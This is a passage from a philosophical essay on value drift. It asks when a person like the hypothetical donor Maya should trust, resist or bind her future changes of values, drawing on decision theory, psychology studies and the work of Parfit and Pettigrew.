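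We can add a doubt like Ann's to Maya's calculation. Suppose there is some chance that, once in the seminar, Maya will end up giving to people regardless of what she reads, because everyone there admires people who do. Her gift would then be worth 50, as she judges it now. Otherwise, studying is worth 61.5, as before. If that chance is more than about 13%, she should stay away, because the expected value of studying is then below the 60 she can get by giving immediately.

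That condition isn't demanding, and some people will think they meet it. But they need a reason to expect that they will respond badly. Expecting to change their minds isn't enough, because Maya expects to change hers even if she responds perfectly. Neth compares such cases to refusing to talk to a manipulative person who says only true things, and to marking essays without knowing who wrote them. A marker who hides the names still reads the essays, and Maya might likewise read the lecturer's papers at home, where nobody will notice which side she takes.

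Another exception concerns people who dislike risk. In *Instrumental rationality, epistemic rationality, and evidence-gathering* (2010), Lara Buchak argued that it isn't always rational to look for more evidence before making a decision, because the possible gains may not outweigh the risk of being misled. The underlying theory lets a person give extra weight to the worst outcomes. As Campbell-Moore and Salow explain in *Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence* (2019), the calculation starts with the value of the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement on it, multiplied by *r*(*p*), where *p* is the probability of getting at least that improvement. This is ordinary expected value when *r*(*p*) = *p*, but a cautious person uses an *r*(*p*) smaller than *p*, such as *p*².

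For a cautious Maya with *r*(*p*) = *p*³, a gift to hens is worth only 0.6³ × 100 = 21.6 without further study, so she would give to people for a certain 50. If she studied, she would switch to hens only if her confidence rose to 96%. Studying would give her a 1% chance of ending up with nothing, a 75% chance of 50 and a 24% chance of 100. Its risk-weighted value is 0.99³ × 50 + 0.24³ × 50, or about 49.2, which is less than 50, so she would decline to study. With the milder *r*(*p*) = *p*², studying is worth about 51.9, so she would study.

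So Buchak's theory can justify avoiding arguments, but in this example it doesn't help someone who wants to protect her concern for hens. The cautious Maya has already given up on hens because they are a gamble, and she avoids only the small risk of being won back. *Risk Aversion and Elite-Group Ignorance* applies the same theory to people in dominant social groups and concludes that it can be rational for them to stay ignorant of their privileges. That conclusion will make many readers doubt that this sort of caution is rational. Someone who eats eggs every morning could use the same reasoning to avoid finding out about hens at all.

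### If caring isn't a kind of confidence

All of these calculations treat Maya's concern as confidence in a moral claim. A moral realist can accept this, and so can someone who thinks a person's idealised values settle what matters, because Maya can be 60% confident that her idealised values would count hens fully. Even on Frankfurt's view, she can be unsure which of two things she loves more. But if her concern is a final preference that nothing could show to be right or wrong, there is no claim for her to be 60% confident in.

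Suppose a gift to hens is worth 60 to Maya because that is how much she cares about them, and a gift to people is worth 50. She foresees a 75% chance that study will make her prefer people. Judged by her present preferences, studying first is worth 0.75 × 50 + 0.25 × 60 = 52.5, compared with 60 for giving now. The same months of study, with the same effect on her behaviour, now produce a loss instead of a small gain, and the loss is larger than the one from fading.

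Good's theorem can't prove that changing one's values is harmless, because it assumes that a person's values stay fixed while they learn. Neth makes the same assumption and explicitly sets aside experiences that change what a person values. To the extent that Maya is unsure what matters and thinks study bears on that question, the theorem shows that she has no reason to fear study. It doesn't show this if she loves hens and doesn't care whether she is right to love them.

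Most people are probably somewhere in between. Maya may be unsure how much hens matter and also be attached to them regardless of the answer. She would then have some reason to study and some reason not to, and no theorem determines how she should weigh them.

Concern can also change while confidence in D stays the same. At 40, Maya may still be 60% confident that hens count fully but no longer be moved by it. Her confidence satisfies the reflection principle. We can still apply the one-way test if we ask about her concern as well as her confidence. On Broome's rule, she should care about hens in proportion to their expected importance. If she foresees caring less without a fall in that expected importance, she foresees that her concern will no longer match her beliefs.

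Philosophical arguments fit the model less well than evidence about nervous systems does. The person in Good's proof, unlike real people, has already drawn every logical conclusion from their beliefs, so they would learn nothing new from an argument that used only premises they accepted. A reasonable way to patch the model is to say that Maya learns a fact about the argument, such as that she has looked for a flaw in it for months and found none. How much that should count depends on how good she is at finding flaws, which she may not know.

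### Knowing too much to listen

Maya might object that 60% is far too low. She may think she knows that hens matter, and then a well-known puzzle seems to entitle her to ignore the other side altogether. Saul Kripke presented it in a lecture in 1972, and Gilbert Harman put it into print the following year. Applied to Maya, it goes like this:

- She knows that hens matter.
- If hens matter, any evidence that they don't is misleading.
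- So she knows that any such evidence is misleading.
- If she accepts misleading evidence, she will lose a true belief or gain a false one, and she wants above all to avoid that.
- So she should resolve now not to let any such evidence influence her.

Hardly anyone accepts the conclusion as a general policy, because it would let people close their minds about everything they know. Harman's answer was that new evidence can make someone lose knowledge. After Maya hears a strong argument that hens don't matter, she may no longer know that they do. If so, she also no longer knows that the argument is misleading, and she has no right to ignore it.

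Kripke replied that he was talking about a resolution made in advance. Harman's answer doesn't explain why Maya shouldn't skip the seminar today, while she still has her knowledge, or take a pill that would stop her from ever changing her mind.

One response is that we can know something without being certain of it. Suppose Maya is 99% confident that hens count fully and could find out the truth without giving anything up. The expected value of her gift is 99 if she doesn't look and 0.99 × 100 + 0.01 × 50 = 99.5 if she does. Even a small chance of correcting a serious mistake is worth having if she gives up nothing for it. This response makes her decision depend on her confidence rather than on what she knows, which some philosophers would prefer to avoid.

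Salow (2024), in *Fallibility and Dogmatism*, offers a solution that doesn't need probabilities. If Maya believes the seminar contains an argument that would rightly make her give up her belief, she shouldn't hold that belief now, whether or not she goes, for the same reason that the small-town scientist shouldn't. If she believes it contains no such argument, she has nothing to avoid. Similarly, if you read in one good newspaper that Arsenal won last night, you don't avoid the other newspapers, because you expect them to report the same score.

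In the remaining case, she thinks the seminar might contain such an argument. Salow compares this to guessing the weight of a suitcase. It feels like about 15 kg, so you believe it weighs between 12 and 18 kg. You could find out whether it weighs more than 17.5 kg. If it doesn't, you will still believe it weighs less than 18 kg, but if it does, you will have to give up that belief. Since you think the belief is true, it looks as if finding out could only make you worse off.

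It's a mistake to judge the second outcome by what you believe now instead of by what you believe on the supposition that the suitcase weighs more than 17.5 kg. On that supposition, you aren't sure that it weighs less than 18 kg, so you have no grounds for calling the lost belief true. Similarly, Maya should ask how confident she would be in her view about hens, supposing that a strong argument against it had survived her best efforts to refute it. If she would be much less confident, she can't now describe being persuaded by that argument as losing the truth.

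Some philosophers are more willing to accept the conclusion. *Kripke and the dogmatism paradox* (2016) argues that there may be nothing wrong with ignoring evidence against what you do know, if all you want is to keep true beliefs and avoid false ones. It compares this to a dying woman who doesn't know that the cup in front of her would cure her. In one sense she should drink, but she can't act on that advice. In the same sense, perhaps Maya should ignore the philosophers if she knows that hens matter. But as *Dogmatism and Dogmatism* points out, we treat evidence according to what we think we know, and we can think we know something false.

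Kripke allowed that a dogmatic strategy is sometimes rational. Salow's solution assumes that people will respond sensibly to what they hear and keep the evidence they already have. If Maya has good reason to think that the seminar will muddle her, or that she will forget what she saw at the farm, she can stay away without being dogmatic. Her reason is then a doubt about her own later judgement, and it would be just as good if she didn't know that hens matter and were only 60% confident that they do.

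## How to tell learning from drift

Whether Maya can trust her later judgement depends on what shapes it. Larks, the commenter who thought that changes we would endorse are rare, listed four possible causes of value change in *Is value drift net-positive, net-negative, or neither?*: reflection on conflicting values, a blow to the head, propaganda and the half-conscious pursuit of status.

Larks thought that people's views about drift depend on how common they believe each cause to be. Larks gave no evidence that most apparent reflection is really propaganda or status-seeking. Such evidence would be hard to collect, because people who have deceived themselves will sincerely report that they thought hard.

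C looks like reflection, and E covers both the injury and the propaganda. D fits the list less well. Maya may have half noticed that her new friends found hens a tiresome subject, which would make her change a case of status. But she may have got used to not thinking about hens, as the Bay Area reader got used to inequality.

At 24, Maya can ask whether she expects to care less on average. At 40, she needs a way to judge a change that has already happened. Four questions might help, and these are the likely answers:

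| Question | C: an argument | D: wearing away | E: injury or propaganda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would Maya at 24 approve of how the change came about? | Yes | No | No |
| Does Maya at 40 approve of her new values? | Yes | Probably | Probably |
| Would the same reasons have persuaded her in another order or setting? | If the argument is good | There were no reasons | Injury: no reasons. Propaganda: perhaps not |
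| Would she accept the same process in people she disagrees with? | Yes | Only if she is consistent | No |

### Asking the younger Maya

The younger Maya would dislike giving up on hens in C as much as in D. But she could accept a good argument as a fair way to change her mind, and she wouldn't accept a mortgage or a head injury as one. So whether she approves of the process separates C from D and E, as we would hope.

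But her answer depends on how we describe the process. At 24 she might approve of getting to know people with different lives and finding out what matters to them, which is a fair description of the dinner parties in D. She might also approve of studying philosophy, though in C she changes her mind because she admires the lecturer. She could try to rule out such cases by describing the process in more detail, but she can't know beforehand which details will matter.

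Maya's standards at 24 could also be bad. A boy raised in a sect that trusts only its own books might find an outside history of the sect at 20, read about the founder's frauds and leave. At 15 he would have condemned reading such a book, yet he has plainly learned something. People also learn from things they would never agree to go through. Losing her father might teach Maya how much an hour of company is worth to a dying person, but she wouldn't approve of bereavement as a way to learn it.

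### Asking the older Maya

We can't rely on the older Maya to judge whether her values have improved, even though she knows more about what happened to her. The victim of propaganda in Larks's example ends up loving "Dear Leader", and will presumably be glad to. Jurczyk's more general point is that we tend to think our values are good whatever they are, because they are what we think is important. Maya can see a fall in her donations on her bank statement, but a change for the worse in her values is harder to notice because it also worsens the standard she would use to judge them.

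Even when the older self has good reason to be glad, this may not count in favour of the change. Elizabeth Harman discusses such cases in "'I'll Be Glad I Did It' Reasoning and the Significance of Future Desires" (2009). A girl who has a baby at 14 will probably be glad later, because she loves the child, but it doesn't follow that having a baby at 14 was a good idea. Similarly, Maya at 40 may love her house and friends and be glad of the life that brought them, but this doesn't show that she was right to stop caring about hens.

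We would learn more if the older Maya disapproved of the change. If she wishes she still cared, she can't think she has learned that hens don't matter. We can also tell her how the change came about and see whether she approves of that. Suppose she believes that an argument persuaded her, but her old diary shows that she had lost interest in hens two years before she read the argument. She may still think the argument is sound, but she can no longer say that it changed her mind. This test won't work on everyone, since a thoroughly indoctrinated person might hear the whole story and feel grateful.

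### Another order or another room

If the argument in C is good, it should persuade Maya just as well alone at home as in a seminar full of people who admire the lecturer. Suppose twenty of her friends read the same paper, ten in the seminar and ten alone. If eight people in the seminar accept its conclusion and only two of the solitary readers do, social influence probably explains much of the difference, unless the discussion cleared up something the solitary readers missed.

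Many ordinary convictions would fail this test. In *If You're an Egalitarian, How Come You're So Rich?* (2000), the philosopher G. A. Cohen wrote that he accepted the distinction between statements true because of what their words mean and statements true because of how the world is. He had studied at Oxford, where most people accepted it, and thought he would probably have rejected it if he had gone to Harvard. This disturbed him, but he didn't give up the distinction.

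Altruists are in much the same position. Fifteen of the 18 people Jurczyk interviewed said they would stop being effective altruists if they lost their connection with the community, for example by moving to a place without a local group or falling out with other members. Some may have meant only that they would stop calling themselves effective altruists. But if Maya's concern at 24 couldn't have survived a move away from other activists, it depended on her setting, just as its gradual decline does in D.

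Learning often depends on order, too. A student who can't follow a proof in the first week of a course may find it convincing in the tenth, and nobody would call that indoctrination. The two idealised Mayas who read the same books in different orders are a harder case, because neither order is obviously the right one. And propaganda that worked on everybody, in any order and any room, would pass this test as easily as a sound argument.

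### Tom and the egg industry

Suppose Tom, at 24, lobbies for the egg industry. He marries a vegetarian, makes friends with people who keep rescued hens, and by 40 no longer cares enough to lobby. Nobody has argued with him. If Maya says that Tom has seen sense, but that she would have drifted in D, she may be judging only by where each of them ended up. Worley's comparison of altruists with racists raised the same worry. She can be consistent more easily in C. If she would like Tom to hear a good argument for caring about hens, she should be willing to hear a good argument against it.

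Still, two processes that sound alike can differ in whether they provide evidence. Tom's friends keep hens, so he sees what hens are like, whereas Maya learns nothing about hens from people who never mention them. Likewise, a bigot who softens after working alongside the people he despised has had evidence about them, while someone who becomes a bigot because his drinking companions are bigots has had no evidence about the people he now despises.

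A person can also apply a bad standard consistently. Someone who thinks people should believe what their parents believed will accept this way of forming beliefs even in people they disagree with, but inheriting beliefs doesn't teach anyone what matters.

### Changes that reveal a "true self"

Experiments suggest that most people aren't very even-handed when telling learning from drift. Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) studied the common belief that everyone has a "true self" deep inside. In one study, 130 people read short descriptions of someone whose behavior had changed, such as a neglectful father who became a caring one, or the reverse. They were more likely to say that a change came from the person's true self when it was a change for the better. In another study, with 201 people, the answers depended on the participants' politics.

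Lee and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, repeated both studies with 803 Americans. Each participant judged four good changes and four bad ones, attributing each to the true self, to a "surface self" learned from society, or to neither. On average, they attributed 2.72 of the good changes and 2.14 of the bad ones to the true self. This effect was clear but smaller than in the original study.

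The political effect was larger than in the original study. Participants rated on a nine-point scale how far each change came from a true self emerging. Some changes were towards conservative values, such as an atheist becoming religious, and others towards liberal ones, such as a sexist coming to believe in equality. Liberals rated the liberal changes 6.11 on average and the conservative changes 4.89. Conservatives rated the conservative changes 6.63 and the liberal changes 5.57.

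Participants knew what the person used to do and now does, but not whether an argument, new friends or an injury had come in between. So they were judging where a change came from largely by whether they liked the result. Judging this way, Maya's old friends will say she lost herself in D, while her new friends may say she has finally relaxed and become who she really is.

The values someone ends up with can sometimes be evidence of whether they learned. If cruelty is wrong, someone who gives it up is more likely to have learned something than someone who takes it up. But this helps only people whose values are already right, and the liberals and conservatives in these studies can't all be right about the changes they disagree on.

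The same habit may affect how people see a head injury. Heiphetz and colleagues (2018) describe an earlier experiment by Tobia, in which adults thought a fictional character's identity had changed more after a change for the worse than after one for the better. Maya's friends might say that she was no longer herself if her injury made her cruel, but that it had brought out her better nature if it made her kind, although she would have learned nothing in either case.

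These studies asked about other people, and finding someone's true self isn't quite the same as learning what matters. But there is some reason to expect people to be at least as generous to themselves. Lee and Feldman asked participants to rate how morally good the true self is, from 0 to 100. On average, participants rated their own at 82.8 and the average person's at 71.8. At 24, Maya probably thinks of her conversion at university as finding out who she really was, and at 40 she may think the same about losing interest in hens.

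### Becoming a vampire or a parent

Some changes seem to leave nobody in a position to judge them. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul imagines that you have one chance to become a vampire and can never change back. Your friends have all done it and say they love it, but they also say you can't understand what it is like until you are a vampire.

Paul calls an experience *epistemically* transformative if it teaches you something you could learn only by having it, as tasting a new fruit does. It is *personally* transformative if it also changes what you care about most. Paul thinks becoming a parent is often both. The usual way to choose is to estimate how good each outcome would be for you and compare them, but Paul argues that you can't do this if you don't know what an outcome would be like. You can still decide whether you want to find out, and become whoever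 the experience makes you.

If Maya is considering having a child at 32, the four questions don't help her much. She can't fully approve or disapprove of a process she doesn't understand. Her older self will probably be delighted, but mostly because she will love the child. The vampires are delighted with their change too, so her delight would be weak evidence that she had learned something rather than drifted. There is no argument she could test in a different setting, and if she watches other people become parents, she sees the change only from the outside.

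Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa, in "Expecting the Unexpected" (2015), object that we can make rational choices about experiences we can't imagine. Maya can ask people like her how parenthood turned out for them, much as she might trust a friend who says a strange fruit is delicious. This is a good reply to the claim that she can't know what an experience would be worth to her. It helps less if the experience will change her values, because the parents she asks will judge parenthood by the values it gave them.

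Paul's argument also matters less to someone whose main fear is for the hens. Maya doesn't need to know what it is like to love a child to estimate what a child will cost. If donors in her position give $3,000 a year less after they become parents, she can use the values she has at 32 to judge that loss.

### Working towards a value you only partly grasp

Agnes Callard thinks that people often change their values gradually and on purpose. In Minds Almost Meeting's *Aspiration*, she calls this "aspiration", which means working over time to value something new for its own sake. A person who tries to enjoy exercise because it will make them healthier isn't aspiring, since they already value health. Neither is someone who works for years to make a lot of money, if they already know why they want it.

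For example, someone might suspect that there is more to classical music than they can hear. They go to concerts and try to notice what other listeners love. At first they can say very little about why the music is good. If they succeed, they can eventually explain it in detail and see how little they had understood at the start.

Hanson said it had never occurred to him that people might want their values to change. He mainly hears about changes of values from people who fear value drift and want to prevent it, especially in machines descended from ours. Callard thought most people sense that the world is full of good things they can't yet appreciate. For them, a guarantee of keeping exactly their current values would be a loss.

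Callard's account gives another way to tell C from D. If Maya moves to charities for people after a year of reading, visiting clinics and trying to see what other donors see in them, the change is something she did, and she can probably say what she came to appreciate. In D she did none of this. She may be able to talk at length about kitchens, but she has nothing new to say about hens. The comparison is imperfect because most of Callard's examples are about gaining a value. Callard believes people can also aspire to lose one, but said that the book gives only one example of this and expressed some doubt about it.

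Hanson objected that an aspirant may only be learning about values that were fixed all along. If you taste mushrooms and like them, perhaps you always had a liking for them and have just discovered it. In decision theory, we can describe this as finding out which possible world you are in. Suppose Maya thinks opera is equally likely to be worth 8 or 2 to her, so her estimate is 5. If she goes to several operas and loves them, her estimate rises to 8, but the value of opera in each possible world hasn't changed.

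Callard replied by comparing this to mathematics. When you learn a theorem, we could say you discovered you were always the sort of person who would believe it, but it is more natural to say that you learned some mathematics. Looking inside yourself to find a value you already have is also different from going to Paris and coming to love the city. Hanson wasn't persuaded, and doubted that it matters which description we choose.

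Which description is right matters somewhat to a person who fears drift. If Hanson is right, no amount of opera will change Maya's deepest values, because she is only finding out what they are. If Callard is right, Maya may acquire a new value, and she can't use her old values to predict how important it will become to her. Callard warned Hanson that something can look tiny when you start and turn out to be enormous.

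More seriously, aspiration can go wrong while feeling the same. Callard said it can become "pathological", with people or fields of study, when someone is so determined to see the value in something that they keep putting in effort and getting nowhere. A recruit to a cult also begins with a glimpse of something good, trusts people who claim to see more, works hard and ends up fluent in its teachings. A desire for status can also be part of the motive. Hanson imagined wanting to like Paris because people might think him unromantic if he didn't. Callard said this wouldn't count as aspiration if other people's opinion was all he wanted. But beginners can't yet say clearly what they see in a thing, so they will struggle to tell whether they are drawn to it or to the people who admire it.

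### Expecting to stay the same

People also tend to misjudge how much they will change. In *The End of History Illusion* (2013), Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson surveyed more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68 about their personalities, values and preferences. In the study of values, 2,717 adults rated how important ten values were to them, including success and security. Some then rated the values as they would have ten years earlier, and others as they expected to in ten years' time.

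At every age, people predicted less change in their values than people ten years older remembered. For example, 30-year-olds predicted less change than 40-year-olds remembered. The gap was smaller among older participants but remained among those over 50. People seem to believe that they have changed a great deal but will change little from now on.

Jarrett (2013), in *"The End of History Illusion" Illusion*, pointed out that the study didn't follow anyone over time, so the older people may have remembered more change than there was. Quoidbach and colleagues had anticipated this, and also asked people about things they were unlikely to misremember, such as who their best friend was ten years ago. They found the same pattern, but that doesn't show how well people remember their values.

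Another objection is that people may expect to change without knowing in which direction. Suppose Maya rates security at 5 and thinks she is equally likely to rate it at 3 or 7 in ten years. Her best single guess is 5, so the study would record that she expects no change, although she is sure her rating will change by 2 points. The mathematician Jordan Ellenberg made a similar point about preferences, as Berreby reports. If each of your five favourite things has a 30% chance of changing, you should answer "the same" when asked about each one, even though there is an 83% chance that at least one will change.

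To deal with this, Quoidbach and colleagues asked another 1,163 people simply how much they had changed, or would change, "as a person". People still predicted less change than others remembered. This answers the objection in part, but the question wasn't specifically about values.

In *A Longitudinal Study of Differences between Predicted, Actual, and Remembered Personal Change*, Molouki, Bartels and Urminsky (2017) questioned 155 students twice, a year apart, and 203 graduating students twice, four months apart. Averaged across measures of personality, values and general knowledge, participants changed more than they had predicted, by about 0.7 of a standard deviation. Some of the measured change is probably noise, since few people fill in the same questionnaire identically twice.

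Their more interesting finding suggests that people foresee some of their improvements but few of their declines. In the year-long study, students whose personality scores fell had predicted a rise of 3.6 points on a 100-point scale, but their scores dropped by an average of 12.3. Students whose scores rose had predicted a rise of 7.7, and the actual rise was 13.1. The pattern was similar for values. A "decline" here means only that people gave lower ratings to traits and values that most people would like more of.

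Researchers dispute whether the illusion extends to happiness. Harris and Busseri (2019), in *Is there an 'end of history illusion' for life satisfaction?*, used data from 2,390 American adults surveyed three times, about nine years apart. Comparing predicted with actual change, they found that 36% of people had expected too little, 26% had expected too much and 38% were right. They concluded that the illusion doesn't describe most people.

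Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2020), in *Your life satisfaction will change more than you think*, reanalysed the same survey and found that people do expect too little change on average. They compared people to the lifts in a skyscraper, which all move while their average height stays about the same. Busseri and Harris (2020), in *Life satisfaction and the 'end of history illusion'*, agreed that people predicted less change on average (0.82 points on a scale from 0 to 10) than they experienced (0.97 points). But they replied that the direction of change also matters, and that on average people expected more improvement than they got. The two teams' figures are compatible, but both are about life satisfaction rather than values.

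Wright, Krämer and colleagues (2026), in *Personality traits are less stable than people think*, asked 887 Americans how much various characteristics change over a lifetime, and compared the answers with surveys that had followed 166,971 people in four countries. Participants thought that personality changes less than almost anything else on the list, but in the surveys it changed about as much as things like income and life satisfaction, and often more. Participants were judging people in general, so this doesn't show that they misjudged themselves.

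The evidence that people underestimate changes in their own values is fairly good, but less conclusive than the word "illusion" suggests. Jurczyk's interviews with 18 altruists fit this evidence. Nine thought they were unlikely to drift, and only two put their chances near the 40–50% over five years that earlier figures suggested. The nine may have been right, because they were unusually committed, but Jurczyk advised altruists to assume drift is more likely than it feels.

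The older Maya has just as much reason to be careful. At 40, she may think that she was naive at 24 and has now worked out what matters. But she probably thought she had worked it out at 24 too, and at 56 she may think she was still naive at 40.

### What the feeling of having learned is worth

Suppose Larks is right, and only 20 of every 100 changes that seem to come from reflection really do. Suppose also that people feel they have learned something after 90% of the genuine changes and 80% of the rest, since they approve of their new values either way. These figures are invented, but the true-self studies make it plausible that the two percentages are close. Out of 100 people, 18 would be right to feel they had learned something and 64 would be wrong. So the feeling should raise Maya's confidence that she has learned something from 20% to only 22%.

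Better evidence would be something that usually accompanies learning but rarely accompanies other changes of mind. For example, Maya might name the premise that changed her mind, show that she still cared about hens when she first came across it, and point to a friend who disagreed with her but couldn't find the flaw. If people can do this after 60% of genuine changes and 10% of the others, then 12 of the 20 people who have learned can do it, as can 8 of the 80 who haven't. Maya's confidence that she has learned should therefore rise to 60%.

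If she starts from a more optimistic view than Larks's, she will end up more confident. If she assumes that half of such changes are genuine, the feeling alone raises her confidence from 50% to 53%, and the better evidence raises it to 86%. But she should be honest about when she went looking for the argument. People who are tired of giving have a good reason to want one, and if they search long enough they will probably find one that their friends can't answer.

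## When to bind your later self

If Maya can't rely on herself at 40 to tell learning from drift, she may want to make some decisions binding at 24. She could sign away money she doesn't have yet, or ask someone to hold her to her plans. Parfit describes a man who does both.

A young Russian in the nineteenth century will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He signs a legal document that will give the land away automatically unless his wife agrees to revoke it, and he makes her promise to refuse if he ever changes his mind. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them, she should regard the man making the request as only his "corrupted later self". In middle age, he asks her to revoke the document.

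Someone who receives a promise can normally release the other person from it, unless something clouds the recipient's judgement. If a smoker makes you promise never to hand over any cigarettes, you can ignore the begging later, because it comes from the addiction. But the Russian may be clear-headed in middle age. Parfit compares him to a general who orders his troops to attack at dawn and to disregard any later order. If the general then tells them to retreat, they should retreat. By that reasoning, the Russian's wife is free to do what he now asks.

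Parfit thinks the wife can still believe she isn't released from her promise, if she believes the man asking is not the one she made it to. On his view, what matters in a person's survival is psychological connections, such as memories and character traits, which can be stronger or weaker. When they are weak enough, we can talk about an earlier self and a later self. The wife loves the young man she married, and thinks his cynical successor can't release her from her promise to that young man.

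### The older man's complaint

The older man might object that he was never consulted. Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, argues that the story relies on the principle that only the self who received a promise can cancel it, but breaks the principle that goes with it, that a self can bind only itself. If the older man is a different self, the younger one has signed away someone else's inheritance. If they are the same self, the older man can release his wife from her promise.

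Beck also points out that the wife will have changed over twenty years, so her promise should bind her less too. Her husband still has many of his younger self's memories and traits, so he keeps some of his right to release her. Beck thought it was unclear whether these effects cancel out. Also, if the young man no longer exists, the woman is his widow and not the wife whose consent the document requires.

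One reply is that signing a document isn't the same as making a promise. People constantly decide what their later selves will own. Someone who spends all their savings at 30 leaves less for themselves at 50, and we don't usually call this theft. But the Russian hadn't inherited the land when he signed it away, so he wasn't just spending what he already owned.

I think the older man has a complaint, but it may not be a strong one. The peasants also have an interest in the land, which he did nothing to earn. His complaint would be stronger if his younger self had signed away his wages or left him with nothing to live on. Parfit holds that we shouldn't do to our future selves what it would be wrong to do to other people. By that standard, committing a tenth of your later income is much easier to justify than committing all of it.

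The older man's reason for changing his mind also matters. Suppose his ideals never faded, but he spent ten years studying agriculture and found that the peasants would lose the land to moneylenders unless he set up a bank first. Revoking the document would then serve his original goal. But his wife promised to refuse consent whatever his reason, so keeping her promise would hurt the people it was meant to help.

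### Whose values should count

One reader of Meissner's post on value drift, who was 26, asked whether to follow the values they had at 16, their current values, or the ones they would have at 36. They didn't think the answer was obviously their current values.

Suppose Maya learns at 24 that she will receive $30,000 from a relative when she is 40. She can irrevocably sign over all of it to help hens, or half, or none. She expects her concern to have faded by then, as in D, so that she will want to spend the money on her house. Here is how good each option is by her values at each age:

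| | Sign over all | Sign over half | Sign over none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values at 24 | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| Values at 40 | 0 | 7 | 10 |
| Average of the two | 5 | 7 | 5 |

Spending half the money scores 7 rather than 5 because the first $15,000 does the most good, whether it's spent on hens or a leaking roof.

If only her present values count, Maya should sign over all of it. Parfit defends this answer for desires that rest on values or ideals. If Maya believes at 24 that putting a kitchen before the hens would be contemptible, she can't sensibly give a later preference for the kitchen the same weight as her present preference for the hens.

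The main objection is that being 24 doesn't make Maya a better judge than she will be at 40, when she could equally say that her younger self was wrong. Parfit took this seriously, but pointed out that if Maya should give weight to her later values because she might be wrong now, she should also give weight to the values of everyone else who is as likely to be right. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks she should defer only to her later self, but it doesn't show that she is right at 24.

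Maya should sign over nothing if she should judge each effect by the values she will have when she feels it. That rule is often sensible. *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew, 2018) gives the example of Erik, whose pension scheme offers him a trip to a theme park when he is ninety if he pays an extra £50 this month. He would love the trip now but probably won't at ninety, so he should keep his £50.

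Thomas Nagel's *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970) gives this answer some support. Nagel thought that reasons hold across time, so if you will have a reason to do something later, you have a reason to prepare for it now. He imagined a young man who values sex, spontaneity and risk but expects to value security, status and wealth in twenty years. The young man could treat both sets of values as preferences and take care not to ruin his chances of becoming respectable.

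But Nagel also allowed the young man to give his later values no weight if he is sure they are worthless. His reasons would still hold across time, because he thinks his present values will be just as valid in twenty years. If Maya thinks that hens matter whatever anyone feels about them, she can sign over all the money and still meet Nagel's demand.

The main objection to using later values is that they can be bad, or just easy to satisfy. As Parfit points out, a young man who gave full weight to his later values might have to avoid signing petitions that could embarrass him in middle age. Using later values also favours the pill that would make Maya content however hens are treated. In *Prudence* (1980), Bricker accepts something like this, because he thinks being prudent involves learning to want what you get as well as getting what you want. That is good advice about what to have for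 dinner, but learning to be content would not improve how the hens are treated.

Bricker thought that neither age should decide alone. He describes a man who achieves everything he wanted in his youth and looks back on it in old age with disgust. To judge such a life, Bricker proposed merging a person's preferences at different times into a single ranking. Pettigrew's book develops a similar idea. Pettigrew, who had spent years deciding whether to adopt a child, suggests that we treat ourselves as a group of selves with different values. The group should choose the option *a* with the highest expected value of

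Σ αᵢ*U*ᵢ(*a*),

where *U*ᵢ(*a*) is how good the outcome is by the values of self *i*, and αᵢ is the weight of that self. The weights add up to 1.

If both Mayas have equal weight, she should sign over half. If the younger Maya's weight is above 0.7, she should sign over all of it, and if it is below 0.3, she should sign over nothing. Pettigrew doesn't think rationality alone can determine the weights. He suggests giving more weight to selves whose values are close to our present ones, and sometimes to past selves whose sacrifices we benefit from.

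Pettigrew gives the example of Fernando, who can bind himself now to giving a tenth of his pension to charity. Fernando knows that when he retires he will want to leave the money to his children. Pettigrew thinks he should probably bind himself, because his later values are far from his present ones and so get less weight. The older Fernando can't override this just by wanting more strongly to leave the money to his children, because his values get less weight as they become more extreme.

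Burri (2022), in *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, raises the main objection by reversing the case. Fernanda would like to spend a tenth of her pension on quirky portraits, but knows that when she retires she will want to give it to charity. If values similar to her present ones get more weight, she should commit the money to portraits now. Burri thinks she can at least reasonably give her later values more weight because they are morally better. Pettigrew's formula allows this, but it allows so many other weightings that it gives Fernanda little guidance.

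The formula also has a more technical problem, which Pettigrew acknowledges. Its answer can depend on how finely we describe the outcomes. In his example of adopting a girl called Sophie, adoption scores 2 and not adopting scores 1. If we divide the first outcome according to whether Sophie is an introvert or an extrovert, adoption can score 0, because his values will change as he learns what she is like. He proposes describing the outcomes in enough detail to include everything that any of his selves will care about, which would be hard for someone choosing a pension.

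None of these answers depends on how a person's values change. If the scores in Maya's table stayed the same but an argument had changed her mind, as in C, each answer would lead to the same advice as in D. Yet at 24 she might be glad to let a good argument redirect the money but hate to see it spent on a kitchen.

### A rule for binding

Let *q* be the chance that a change in Maya's values, if it comes, is drift. Suppose that binding herself saves a loss *L* if the change is drift, but forgoes a gain *G* if it is learning. If the change comes, binding gains her *qL* − (1 − *q*)*G* on average. This is positive only if

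*q* > *G*/(*L* + *G*).

If *L* is 40 and *G* is 60, and binding has no other downside, she should bind herself only if *q* is above 0.6. At 0.7, binding gains her 10, and at 0.5 it loses her 10.

The chance that her values will change at all doesn't affect this threshold, because binding makes no difference if they stay the same. But that chance does matter if binding is itself a burden. Suppose *q* is 0.7 and doing the paperwork is equivalent to losing 4. If there is a 50% chance that her values will change, binding gains her 5 on average, which is enough to justify the paperwork. If the chance is only 25%, binding gains her 2.5, which isn't enough.

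The size of *G* depends on what Maya cares about. If she cares only about hens, she gains nothing by being persuaded that people matter more, though she could still gain by learning that her charities don't work. With *G* at 10, she should bind herself if *q* is above 0.2. If she wants to do whatever is good, she has more to lose by shutting out arguments. A reader of Meissner's post argued that to bind yourself, you need to trust your present self as well as distrust your later one.

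So far, binding has meant preventing every change. Maya would usually do better with something that resists fading but yields to argument. Suppose a device prevents 80% of drift and only 10% of learning. Its average gain is

0.8 × 40*q* − 0.1 × 60(1 − *q*) = 32*q* − 6(1 − *q*).

The selective device has a positive expected gain if *q*, the probability that a change would be drift, is above about 0.16. If *q* is 0.5, she can expect to gain 13 from the selective device and to lose 10 from stopping all change. She should stop all change only if she is more than about 87% sure that any change would be drift.

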